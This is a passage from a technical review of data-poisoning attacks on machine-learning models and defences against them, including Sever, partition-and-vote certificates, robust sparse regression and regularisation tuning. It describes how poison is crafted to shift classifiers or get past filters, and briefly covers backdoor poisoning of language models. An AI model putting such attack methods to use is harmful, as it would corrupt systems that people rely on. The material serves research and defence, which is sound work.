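The floor can now be set beside the errors in the two best-known attack experiments:

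| Attack | Poisoned and clean examples | Floor | Error reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on digits, 2012 | 1 and 100 | 1% | 15–20% |
| LASSO on PDFs, 2015 | 75 and 300 | 25% | 20% |

The SVM's error was far above the floor, so the theorem does not rule out a method that resists a single bad image much better. Part of the gap comes from the tiny training set, since the SVM already had an error of 2–5% without poison. The rest probably comes from the hinge loss, which one distant example can increase by any amount. Given enough data, the rule with the fewest training errors comes close to the floor, because each poisoned example can add only one error.

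The LASSO detector could do better than the floor because the floor applies to a method that must work on every possible kind of data, including data built like messages A and B. It does not predict the error on a particular collection of PDFs, where a better method might do much better than 20% and a stronger attack might do more damage. Some real data are much more favourable than the worst case. With 30 poisoned digits for every 100 clean ones, the floor is 30%, but Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit of 7% for telling 1s from 7s, assuming a filter that knew the true class centres.

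Practical methods with guarantees for all data tolerate much less poisoning than the theorem's limit, which is a share of almost ε for a small target error ε. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) reports that, by Kearns and Li's general analysis, linear classifiers can tolerate a share of about ε/d, where d is the number of features. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is hundreds of times less than the limit, ignoring constants.

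### Avoiding the floor with assumptions about the data

The proof relies on a rare message unlike anything else in the data. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) excludes this case by assuming that a margin separates the clean classes and that the clean data are concentrated. Nearly every clean example then has many neighbours on the same side of the boundary, and a small amount of poison cannot outweigh them. For a fixed share of poison, enough data can then make the error as small as desired.

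Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extended this to linear classifiers that use only s of the d features. Their method combines an SVM's loss with a LASSO-style limit:

1. Give every training example an importance between 0 and 1, chosen so that the examples do not vary too much in any direction that involves few features. Extreme examples receive little importance.
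2. Minimise the hinge loss, multiplied by these importances, with ‖w‖ at most 1 and the sum of the absolute weights at most √s.

The number of examples the method needs grows with s² but only slowly with d, so thousands of irrelevant features do little harm. However, the proof covers a share of poison of at most 2⁻²⁸, or about one example in 268 million. Zeng and Shen say that a more careful proof would raise this to 2⁻⁹ divided by the square of the number of clusters in the data. Even with a single cluster, that is one example in 512, less than the share in the 2012 attack. The method may well tolerate more poison in practice than has been proved.

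### Sparse regression with corrupted rows

The natural goal for feature selection is to find the right features despite poisoned data. *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) studied data in which k of p features determine the target and an attacker controls every feature value and the target in some rows.

They first proved that a single corrupted row can defeat LASSO and every similar convex method. The attacker picks k irrelevant features and assigns them the weights that belong to the relevant ones. The added row has zeros for the relevant features, enormous values for the chosen irrelevant ones, and the target that the false weights predict. A model with the false weights fits this row perfectly and has finite error on the clean rows. A model that uses only the relevant features predicts zero for the added row, and the attacker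 can make that error as large as they like, so training never selects the right features.

This attack needs unbounded values, so the PDF detector's cap on keyword counts would have prevented it. But Chen and colleagues also simulated a less obvious attack, against which correcting or discarding large values before training hardly helped.

An exhaustive search can also fail. It tries every way of choosing n rows to trust and k features to use, and keeps the combination with the lowest error. TRIM approximates the row-choosing part of this search. Chen and colleagues constructed a case in which the search picks the wrong features once there are about three corrupted rows for every k + 1 clean ones. When k is 30, that is about one corrupted row for every ten clean ones. This result doesn't contradict the guarantee for an ideal version of TRIM, because that guarantee covers the size of the errors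 and not the choice of features.

Their own method replaces one basic calculation. To judge whether a feature matters, many algorithms multiply its value by the target in each row and add up the products. A large total, positive or negative, suggests a relevant feature. The trimmed version works as follows:

1. Compute the product for every row.
2. Discard the n₁ products that are largest in absolute value, where n₁ is an upper limit on the number of corrupted rows.
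3. Add up the rest.
4. Do this for every feature and keep the k features with the largest totals.

Suppose a relevant feature has products of 3, 2, 4, 3 and 2 on five clean rows, for a total of 14. A corrupted row with a product of −40 would change the total to −26, but trimming one product restores it to 14. The attacker does better with a product of −3.9, because the method then discards the clean 4 and keeps the −3.9, which leaves 6.1. In general, each corrupted row can shift a total by at most twice the largest clean product.

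Chen and colleagues proved that the method finds the right features as long as the corrupted share is below about 1/(√k × log p), up to an unspecified constant. For k = 30 features out of p = 114, as in the PDF experiment, the expression is about 4%. The proof assumes that feature values are independent random numbers centred on zero, which is not true of keyword counts. In a simulation with 4,000 features, of which 10 were relevant, the trimmed method found more of the relevant features than LASSO. Beyond about 4% corruption, LASSO set nearly all weights close to zero.

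The conference version, *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (2013), builds the trimmed calculation into LASSO, and *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (Liu, 2015) does the same for the elastic net. Two of the three methods that Xiao and colleagues attacked therefore have versions with some proved tolerance of poisoned data.

The tolerated share in the 2013 result shrinks as the number of relevant features grows. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018) removed this dependence in *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*. Their algorithm starts with all weights at zero. It then repeatedly computes how each training example would change the weights, estimates the average change with a method that a few outliers cannot distort, applies that change, and keeps only the largest weights. If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the error in the weights is at most proportional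 to σε, where ε is the corrupted share and σ is the size of the random noise in the targets, so the algorithm recovers the weights exactly when there is no noise.

This guarantee needs more examples than ordinary sparse regression, about k² log p rather than a number proportional to k log p. When k is 30, that is roughly 30 times as many. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient method in a broad class can avoid the k² factor. Sasai and Fujisawa later obtained sharper error bounds in *Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients* (2022), and these bounds also allow for occasional very large noise in the targets.

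The problem is much easier if the attacker can change only the targets. Karmalkar and Price (2019) showed in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* that minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors is then enough.

| Method | What the attacker can corrupt | Share tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, trimmed products | Features and targets | About 1/(√k × log p) |
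| Liu and colleagues, robust average push | Features and targets | A constant, of unspecified size |
| Karmalkar and Price, absolute errors | Targets only | Up to about 23.9% |

The 23.9% figure is exact for that method when the feature values follow a bell curve. None of these results applies directly to the 2015 attack on PDFs, because the attacker also chose the features and the data do not fit their assumptions.

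### Sever: removing examples by their pull on the model

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced a filter that works with almost any learning method, including SVMs. Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor, had also worked on the attacks that defeated earlier filters. Sever examines each example's gradient, which describes how the example would change the model's weights during training. In an SVM, only examples that violate the margin have any such effect.

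To move the model far, poisoned examples must pull hard and in roughly the same direction. Sever looks for this pattern:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of every example and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain and repeat.

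The direction matters because distance alone is a poor way to identify poisoned examples when there are many features. Suppose that gradients have 10,000 uncorrelated components, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean gradient then lies about 100 units from the average, since √10,000 = 100. If the attacker places 1% of the examples at that distance, all in one direction, a filter based on distance cannot distinguish them from clean examples, but they move the average by about 1 unit. They also add about 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the variance in that direction, where clean data have a variance of 1, so Sever detects them easily.

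Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if the gradients of the clean data do not vary too much in any direction, Sever ends at a model where the true average gradient has size at most about σ√ε. Here σ measures that variation and ε is the corrupted share of the data. The bound does not grow with the number of features, and for a convex problem it implies that the loss is close to the best possible. The guarantee for the hinge loss is much weaker, allowing an excess loss of about ε to the power ¼. With 1% of the data poisoned, that is about 0.32 before constants, which is too much to guarantee a useful spam filter.

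The experiments were more encouraging. The group trained an SVM with 5,116 word features on 4,137 of the Enron emails and generated poison with Koh and colleagues' algorithm under 96 settings. The error without poison was 3%. With 1% poison, Sever's error under the worst of these attacks was 7.34%. The other defences, which included filters based on distance, loss and gradient length, had worst-case errors between 13.43% and 20.48%.

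With 3% poison, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Of 48 attacks at this level, 42 never pushed the error above 7%, but the other six did considerably more damage. In those six, the first trained model classified some of the poisoned points correctly, with enough margin that they had no gradient, so Sever could not detect them until it had removed other poison and retrained. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six.

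The tests favoured Sever in four ways. The defender knew how much poison there was and removed a corresponding number of examples. The group tuned the regularisation on clean data, and it added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded. The attacks were built to beat older filters. Choosing the most harmful of 96 settings is a stricter test than running a single attack, but a weaker one than designing poison to evade Sever. The group did tune one attack against Sever, on a ridge regression model for drug data, and the error stayed fairly low.

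The theorem also covers a slightly different version of Sever from the one tested. The version in the proof draws its removal threshold at random and stops when the variation is small enough, while the tested version removed a fixed share of the data in each of a fixed number of rounds.

### Partition and vote

Sever's guarantee requires well-behaved clean data, which a defender cannot easily check after an attack. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence whose guarantee makes no assumption about the data:

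1. Divide the training set into k parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. To classify an input, let all k classifiers vote.

Adding or removing one training example affects only one part of the data, so it can change only one classifier's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. A lead of g votes therefore withstands about g/2 added or removed examples.

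Ties make the exact number slightly smaller in some cases. Suppose 30 classifiers vote "spam" and 20 vote "legitimate". Five poisoned examples can produce a tie at 25 each. The prediction withstands all five if the rule for ties favours "spam", and only four otherwise. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part.

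The guarantee works in both directions, so a defender who has only the poisoned data can use it. If the winning class leads by 30 votes on the received data, and the attacker added at most 14 examples, the clean data would have produced the same prediction. The defender does not need to know which examples are poisoned. But the certificate shows only that the poisoning did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

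The classifiers can be of any type, as long as training on the same part of the data always produces the same classifier. For neural networks, Levine and Feizi had to sort the examples and fix the random numbers used in training. An SVM meets this condition more easily because its training problem is convex and has a single best set of weights.

Around the same time, Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proved guarantees for bagging, in which each classifier trains on a random sample and the samples may overlap. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that these guarantees are probabilistic. Levine and Feizi report that their method typically certified predictions against more poison than bagging did on digits and CIFAR-10 images.

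### What the vote costs

Each certificate needs many voters, but adding voters leaves less training data for each voter. The table shows the main results for added or removed images. "Certified changes" is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Training images | Parts | Certified changes | Accuracy without poison | Average accuracy of one voter |
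|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |

The best result for the digits is a proved tolerance of 509 changes, about 0.85% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the best is about 0.02%. By comparison, Koh and colleagues' attacks used 3% poison, and Xiao and colleagues' attack used up to 20%. Dividing the CIFAR-10 training set into 250 parts instead of 50 made the certificates smaller, because the voting models became so inaccurate that the winning label's lead shrank.

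The certified figures assume, for each test image, that the attacker could use the whole budget to change that one prediction. A single attack on all the images might do less damage than the figures imply.

Voting on digits works well even when the average voter is right only half the time, because the wrong votes are spread over nine other classes. A malware detector has only two classes, so all the wrong votes go to the same class, and the vote would be useless if the voters were right only half the time.

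The 2015 experiment shows how severe this drawback is for small training sets. The winning label needs a lead of 150 votes to withstand 75 added files in a set of 300. That takes at least 150 parts, with an average of two files each, and every voter must agree. About half of the files were malicious, so roughly a quarter of the pairs would contain only harmless ones, and voters trained on those pairs would have no basis for labelling anything malicious. The correct label for a malicious file could then lead by at most about 75 votes, enough to withstand only 37 added files.

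A defender has a better chance against a smaller attack. Fifteen added files were enough to make LASSO's selection almost random. To withstand 15 added files, the correct label needs a lead of about 30 votes. A defender could get that lead by splitting 300 files into 60 parts of five, if 45 of the 60 voters were right. Five PDFs are probably too few to train such a voter. A set of 30,000 files could be split into 60 parts of 500, but the same 15 files would then be a much smaller share of the data.

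A larger training set therefore raises the number of poisoned examples that the vote can withstand, but not their share of the set. If each voter needs m examples to be useful, n examples allow n/m voters, which can withstand at most n/(2m) changes. The share is 1/(2m), or 1% when each voter needs 50 examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do much better. If a task needs at least m clean examples, the conjecture is that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate among n is proportional to n/m. Partition and vote would then be optimal up to a constant factor, if the voters use the most data-efficient learning method available.

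Researchers have found improvements within that constant factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to help train several voters in a planned pattern, which gives each voter more data and leads to larger certificates.

Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi trained each voter on all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this certified half of the CIFAR-10 images against 392 changed labels, with 89.02% accuracy. On the digits 1 and 7, a special version certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007, with 95.5% accuracy. The unlabelled images separate these two digits so well that the labels hardly matter, but an attacker who can add images could undermine that separation.

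Voting could in principle also protect feature selection, because the argument does not depend on what is being voted on. A defender could run LASSO on each part of the training data and keep the features selected in most parts. Each poisoned example could then change the selection in only one part, so the margin of the vote on a feature would determine how many poisoned examples its inclusion or exclusion is certain to withstand. As with predictions, the difficulty would be that LASSO may select different features from small parts even without poison.

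### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models. It divides the training data among several models and combines their outputs as they generate text. On one of its measures, validity, the method certified over 90% of cases against nine poisoned examples, for outputs of at least 20 tokens (word fragments). It also certified a model's choice of software tools when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. In practical tests, it cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to less than 6%. Training takes little extra computation, but generating each answer takes a lot because many models have to run.

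The voting certificate also applies to backdoor attacks, because it compares predictions for the same input, including the trigger, with and without poisoned training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that this protects the user only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. If adding "meeting" to a spam message fools a filter trained on clean data, a certificate against poisoning does not prevent the error.

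Other methods certify a single model without dividing the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes limits on how far a permitted attack could change the trained model. If every model within those limits makes the same prediction, the attack cannot change it. The limits may include models that no attack could produce, so the method can fail to certify a prediction that is safe. It could be combined with voting, for example to show that a poisoned example would not change the vote of the classifier that received it.

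*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids this excess caution by writing every training step as an exact constraint. The solver then either proves that no permitted attack works or finds one that does. This certificate covers step-by-step training, unlike the exact certificates for SVMs and very wide networks, but only for a fixed set of starting weights and a fixed order of the examples.

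The guarantees from voting assume that the attacker can replace an example with anything, which is more than many attackers can do. For instance, a malware author may be able to alter some features of a file only slightly. The method in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the defender specify such limits, including how many examples the attacker can change, by how much, and whether the attacker also alters the input after training. The defence trains on random subsets and adds random noise to features, labels and inputs to mask small changes. This produced the first certificates for bagging against attackers who can change training examples only by a limited amount.

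## Were the attack results too pessimistic? Re-examination from 2020

In the attack experiments of 2012 and 2015, the defender could not respond. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov kept the SVM's constant C at 1, and Xiao and colleagues kept the penalty strength λ fixed as they added more poison. An engineer whose detector had begun to fail would probably adjust such settings. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues raised this objection in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020). In a 2021 workshop paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, the same four researchers concluded that the 2015 study gave an "overly pessimistic view" of what regularisation can do.

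### Retuning the penalty

The setting matters because λ is the threshold a feature must pass for LASSO to select it. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.1, 14 attack files are enough to get the feature selected if the other weights don't change. If the defender raises λ to 0.12, the attacker needs 21, but LASSO also drops any genuine feature that only just passed the old threshold.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, give the fullest version of the argument. Their defender holds a small validation set of trusted examples and uses it to choose λ. Their attacker knows this set and everything else about the system. The problem is then to

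minimise over λ, and maximise over the poison, the loss of w on the trusted set,

where w is whatever training produces from the poisoned data with that λ. The earlier attacks contained only the maximisation.

Read literally, the formula makes the defender commit to a λ before the attacker responds. A defender who tunes λ after the poison has arrived can do at least as well, so the formula is cautious on the defender's behalf. No efficient method solves it exactly, so the group searches for the poison and λ together:

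1. Copy a batch of training examples, flip their labels, and put the copies in place of clean examples.
2. Train the model for a fixed number of steps.
3. Work backwards through those steps to find how the loss on the trusted set depends on λ and on every feature of the poison.
4. Move the poison slightly in the direction that raises this loss, and λ in the direction that lowers it.
5. Retrain and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

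Working backwards takes much less computation than solving the equations used in the 2012 and 2015 attacks. It let the group optimise 350 images, or 274,400 pixel values, at once.

### Three image tasks and up to 35% poison

The experiments used logistic regression and small neural networks with two hidden layers. The tasks were to tell handwritten 0s from 8s, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. Each training set had 5,000 images. The trusted set had 500 images for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. The share of poisoned data rose in steps from 0 to 35%, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

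They compared four ways of setting λ. For logistic regression the pattern was as follows:

| How the defender sets λ | Error without poison | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Rises sharply |
| Once, by cross-validation on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Once, at a very high value | Higher, especially for aeroplanes and frogs | Rises moderately |
| Learned on the trusted set | Low | Rises moderately |

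The second row is close to what Xiao and colleagues did. In the last row, λ started low, rose as the poison increased and then levelled off. The LASSO and ridge penalties gave similar protection, although only ridge has a general guarantee of stability. Regularisation helped the neural networks even more than it helped logistic regression, probably because an attacker has more ways to bend the boundary of a more flexible model.

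### What the objection depends on

Retuning worked because the defender had data the attacker could not alter. Cross-validation on the collected data would not have the same effect, since every split would contain poison. The objection therefore applies only to defenders with trusted examples. Trusted data also changes the comparison with 2015, when the whole training set had 300 files. A defender with 500 trusted files could train on those and ignore the rest, as Koh and colleagues pointed out for filters. But if the trusted set were a tenth to a fifth of the training data, as in these tests, it would have only 30 to 60 files.

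With a learned λ, a larger trusted set lowered the error for aeroplanes and frogs but raised it for the digits and the clothes. The attacker also knows the trusted set and aims the poison at it. Poison aimed at a small set tends to overfit it and does less harm on new data.

Some attacks succeed whatever the penalty. In the one-feature SVM discussed with the 2012 attack, the attacker's example at 25 makes the weight negative for every value of C. Stronger regularisation shrinks the weight but leaves its sign wrong. Regularisation can help more when there are several features, because it mainly shrinks weights that have little support in the data, which a small amount of poison can easily distort.

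Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation often made poisoning more damaging when a sphere filter protected the SVM. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the two results are not directly comparable because the threat models differ. Their later paper, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), is less optimistic about defences in general. It reports that less conspicuous poison got past existing defences for ridge regression, and that some defended models did worse than an undefended one.

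### Which of the 2015 findings survive

The re-examination best supports the earlier finding that poisoning makes feature selection unstable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used the same consistency index to compare the most heavily weighted pixels with and without poison. The index fell as poison increased on all three tasks, under both penalties and however they set λ. A very high λ slowed the fall, more so for ridge than for LASSO, consistent with the 2015 finding that ridge's ranking is steadier. With a learned λ, the index generally lay between its values for no penalty and for a very high one. They tuned λ for low error on the trusted set, and a model can reach low error with different features.

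A defender who cares about which features are selected would need to tune for stability. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang and colleagues do something similar by steering selection away from features whose contribution small input changes can easily disrupt. This does not address poisoned training examples.

The rise in LASSO's error from about 2% to 20% is a fair estimate for a defender who keeps λ fixed or has no trusted data. It was probably too pessimistic for a defender who can retune λ, but the size of the exaggeration is unknown because the later tests used images instead of keyword counts, logistic loss instead of squared loss, and many more training examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not repeat the PDF experiment with a learned λ. They also did not test how little poison makes feature selection almost random under the 2015 conditions, so the figure of less than 5% applies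 only to the 2015 experiment.

### Why some data sets resist poisoning

Tuning is only one reason an attack may do less harm than the early papers suggested. Steinhardt and colleagues had already found that film reviews were far easier to poison than handwritten digits, even when the same filter protected both. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied why some datasets are easier to poison than others when there is no defence.

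Suya and colleagues started with a case simple enough to solve exactly. There is one feature, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the attacker may place poison anywhere between −u and u. The classifier's weight can only be 1 or −1, but its boundary can move. They proved that the attacker needs only two kinds of poison, positive examples at −u and negative examples at u. If u is large enough, the weight changes sign and the classifier misclassifies nearly everything it used to get right. Otherwise, only the boundary shifts.

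The table applies their formula to bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

| Centres of the two classes | Error without poison | Value of u needed to reverse the weight | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 2.3% | about 96 | 97.7% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 30.9% | about 27 | 69.1% |

An attacker who cannot reach that far raises the error by less than 0.1 percentage points in either case. Well-separated classes are therefore harder to reverse, and a limit on feature values can make reversal impossible. A real SVM can also shrink its weight, so the distances in the table are only illustrative.

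For data with many features, Suya and colleagues look at the scores that the clean classifier assigns, leaving out the constant b, and measure three things:

- **Separation:** the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- **Spread:** the standard deviation of the scores within the classes.
- **Room for the attacker:** the difference between the highest and lowest scores of any example the attacker may add.

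They then proved a limit on the error. For the hinge loss, when poison amounts to a share ε of the clean data, the error is at most

(average clean loss) + ε × (1 + room for the attacker)

This is Steinhardt and colleagues' bound with the clean classifier in place of the best available one. If the clean loss is 0.05, ε is 3% and the scores range over 4 units, the error cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 20%. If they range over 100 units, the formula gives 308%, which guarantees nothing. High separation and low spread help by reducing the clean loss.

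Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks on undefended linear SVMs, with 3% poison, and kept the most damaging result for each data set. Adult consists of census records. "Enron, filtered" is the Enron spam data without the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary.

| Data set | Error without poison | Increase from poison, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
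|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The first row uses the same pair of digits as the 2012 attack. In the published examples of that attack, a single image among 100 raised the error to 15–20%. Suya and colleagues criticise such tests for using very small samples of the data. On a larger training set, much better attacks with 3% poison add only 2.4 percentage points to the error. The early result was therefore too pessimistic for these digits, but not for spam, the application that first motivated this research, where the same share of poison adds more than 30 points.

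The filtered Enron data had the lowest error without poisoning and the largest increase in error with it, so good accuracy on clean data does not indicate resistance to poisoning.

The two ratios track the damage well, but this is a correlation across seven data sets. Suya and colleagues also measured separation and spread only on test examples that the clean classifier already got right, which affects the figures for Adult. When they used all the test examples, the ratios tracked Adult's total error under attack but not the increase. The ratios also cannot predict how many points an attack will add to the error. In preliminary tests on 1s and 7s, gradually changing one factor also gradually changed the vulnerability, which suggests that the link is causal.

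If it is, a defender can try to improve the ratios. Adding the sphere and slab filters to the Enron detector cut the attacker's room enough to raise the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. The error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%, probably because the filters didn't change the separation or spread. The researchers also tested better features as a defence, training linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from neural networks of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage from poison fell. The networks were trained on clean data, so this defence also assumes a trusted source.

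### How much poison a particular model takes

Suya and colleagues put an upper limit on the damage that a given amount of poison can do. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) instead ask how much poison an attacker needs for training to end at a particular set of weights w.

When training ends, the pulls of all the examples on the weights must cancel. Let G be w multiplied by the average gradient of the loss on the clean data, measured at w. If G is positive, the clean data pull w towards zero, and the poison must pull it outwards. In logistic regression, a poisoned example for which y·f(x) = t has an outward pull of t/(1 + eᵗ). This is never more than about 0.28, a value it reaches near t = 1.28. A more extreme example already fits w so well that it has almost no pull. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples must therefore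 be at least

τ = G / 0.28

If G is 0.07, the attacker needs at least 25 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, however they are chosen. If the features have no limits, any amount above this threshold is enough. Anyone with the clean data can compute the threshold, τ, without running an attack.

The SVM has a similar threshold, as the one-feature example shows. One attack example at 25 changed the weight from 1 to −0.04. The attacker needs 11 examples to change it to −0.5, because at that weight any example beyond 2 lies outside the margin and does not affect the weight. Yet both weights misclassify all twenty clean examples. So even when one bad model has a high threshold, another with smaller weights may be just as bad and take fewer attack examples to reach.

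For regression with squared loss, Lu and colleagues found no threshold, with or without a penalty on the weights. Suppose 100 clean examples each have a feature of 1 or −1 and a target equal to the feature, so the fitted weight is 1. An attacker can change the weight to (100 − 201)/101 = −1 by adding one example with a feature of 1 and a target of −201.

This attack works only if the attacker can choose any target value. Xiao and colleagues also attacked models with squared loss, but the targets could only be 1 or −1. Under that restriction, the formula gives a maximum pull of 0.25 per example, so a threshold exists and is close to that of logistic regression. Models that predict a quantity, such as a drug dose, are more exposed because an attacker may be able to report extreme values.

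Small changes to training data can also harm regression models. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with 50 features and 100 training examples. An attacker who could change the training data by at most 3% of the overall size of the targets more than doubled the validation error.

### Stronger attacks than before

Lu and colleagues also turned their condition into an attack called gradient cancelling. They first altered a trained model's weights directly to make it as inaccurate as possible. Then they adjusted the poison until its gradient cancelled that of the clean data at those weights. The table shows how far the accuracy of logistic regression on all ten digits fell from 92.35%, its level without poison. The amount of poison is given as a percentage of the clean data.

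| Attack | Fall with 3% poison, in points | Fall with 10% poison, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TGDA, an earlier attack from the same group | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Gradient matching | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| Gradient cancelling | about 23 | 63.8 |
| Gradient cancelling, pixel values kept in the normal range | 11.3 | 26.8 |
| The same, against the Sever filter | 9.7 | 25.5 |

Here the earlier tests had been too optimistic, because their weak attacks made poisoning look almost harmless. The new attack also did more damage to neural networks. Keeping the pixels in their normal range roughly halved the damage to logistic regression, as one would expect if the attacker's freedom to change the data matters. With 0.8% poison and 3,000 voters, Levine and Feizi's voting defence cut the fall from 8.25 to 4.21 points.

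The threshold was a poor guide to the damage, because an attacker can cause errors without reaching the target model exactly. The attack's target weights would have lowered accuracy by 70.9 points. For ten classes, the proved minimum for reaching them exactly is about 29 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. The two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice, gives 115. With only 10 per 100, the attack came within about 7 points of the full 70.9-point drop.

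### Easy and hard targets, 2025 to 2026

Averages can hide large differences between individual targets as well as between data sets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks meant to change how a neural network classifies one chosen image. They ran 900 attacks on pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, one for each combination of 100 images and nine wrong labels, and repeated each attack eight times. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, with changes too small to see, but could not alter their labels.

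The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. About 59% of them worked in every repetition, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Much of the difference depended on how consistently networks trained on clean data had classified the image during training. The success rate was 47% for the 50 aeroplanes classified most consistently and 94% for the 50 classified least consistently. The link disappeared on a harder data set with 200 classes and only 500 images of each. Xu and colleagues think the networks had learned too little from that data set for their behaviour during training to be informative.

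They also used the threshold τ to predict which wrong label would be easiest to produce for a given image. Its predictions were usually right but failed for some classes, including dogs and horses. For neural networks, τ is only a lower bound, so a low value does not prove that an attack will work.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test attacks on the hardest images, because average success rates overstate how well attacks work on them. This is the right test for an attacker who must change one particular decision, such as whether a scanner flags a certain piece of malware. An attacker who can choose among many targets will pick an easy one, so the average understates that attacker's chance of success. Xu and colleagues therefore advise defenders to find their most vulnerable examples in advance and protect those first, for instance by checking them by hand.

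## Attainable goal or illusion: the positions and the evidence from practice, 2022 to 2026

How serious an attack looks often depends on what the experiment allows the attacker and the defender to do, so researchers who accept the same results can still disagree about whether machine learning can be made secure. Some argue that general security is out of reach because attackers adapt. Others hold that security is attainable against a stated threat model. A third group says the model will remain vulnerable, so the system around it must limit the damage. A fourth objects that laboratory threat models are too unrealistic to settle the question. Several researchers hold more than one of these views.

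### The record of broken defences

The main argument for pessimism is that so many defences have failed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed them in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting evasion attacks, and a group led by Florian Tramèr later defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks. For many tasks, no learning algorithm has been proven secure, so NIST calls the design of defences inherently ad hoc and fallible.

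Detecting a disguised input is in principle no easier than classifying it correctly, according to a proof by Tramèr that NIST cites. Suppose a detector accepts every clean input, and for any version altered by up to ε, either the detector raises an alarm or the classifier still gives the right label. If an attacker moves a clean input by at most ε/2, the defender can search all inputs within ε/2 of the result for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that range. Any accepted input the search finds lies within ε of the original, so its label is correct. The defender now has a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2, which is the problem that detection was supposed to avoid. The search could take far too much computation to be practical, so the proof does not show that both tasks are equally hard for a real computer.

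Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that any attack will succeed with enough resources, as is also true of attacks on safes and door locks. They conclude that the purpose of a defence is to make an attack require more resources than it is worth.

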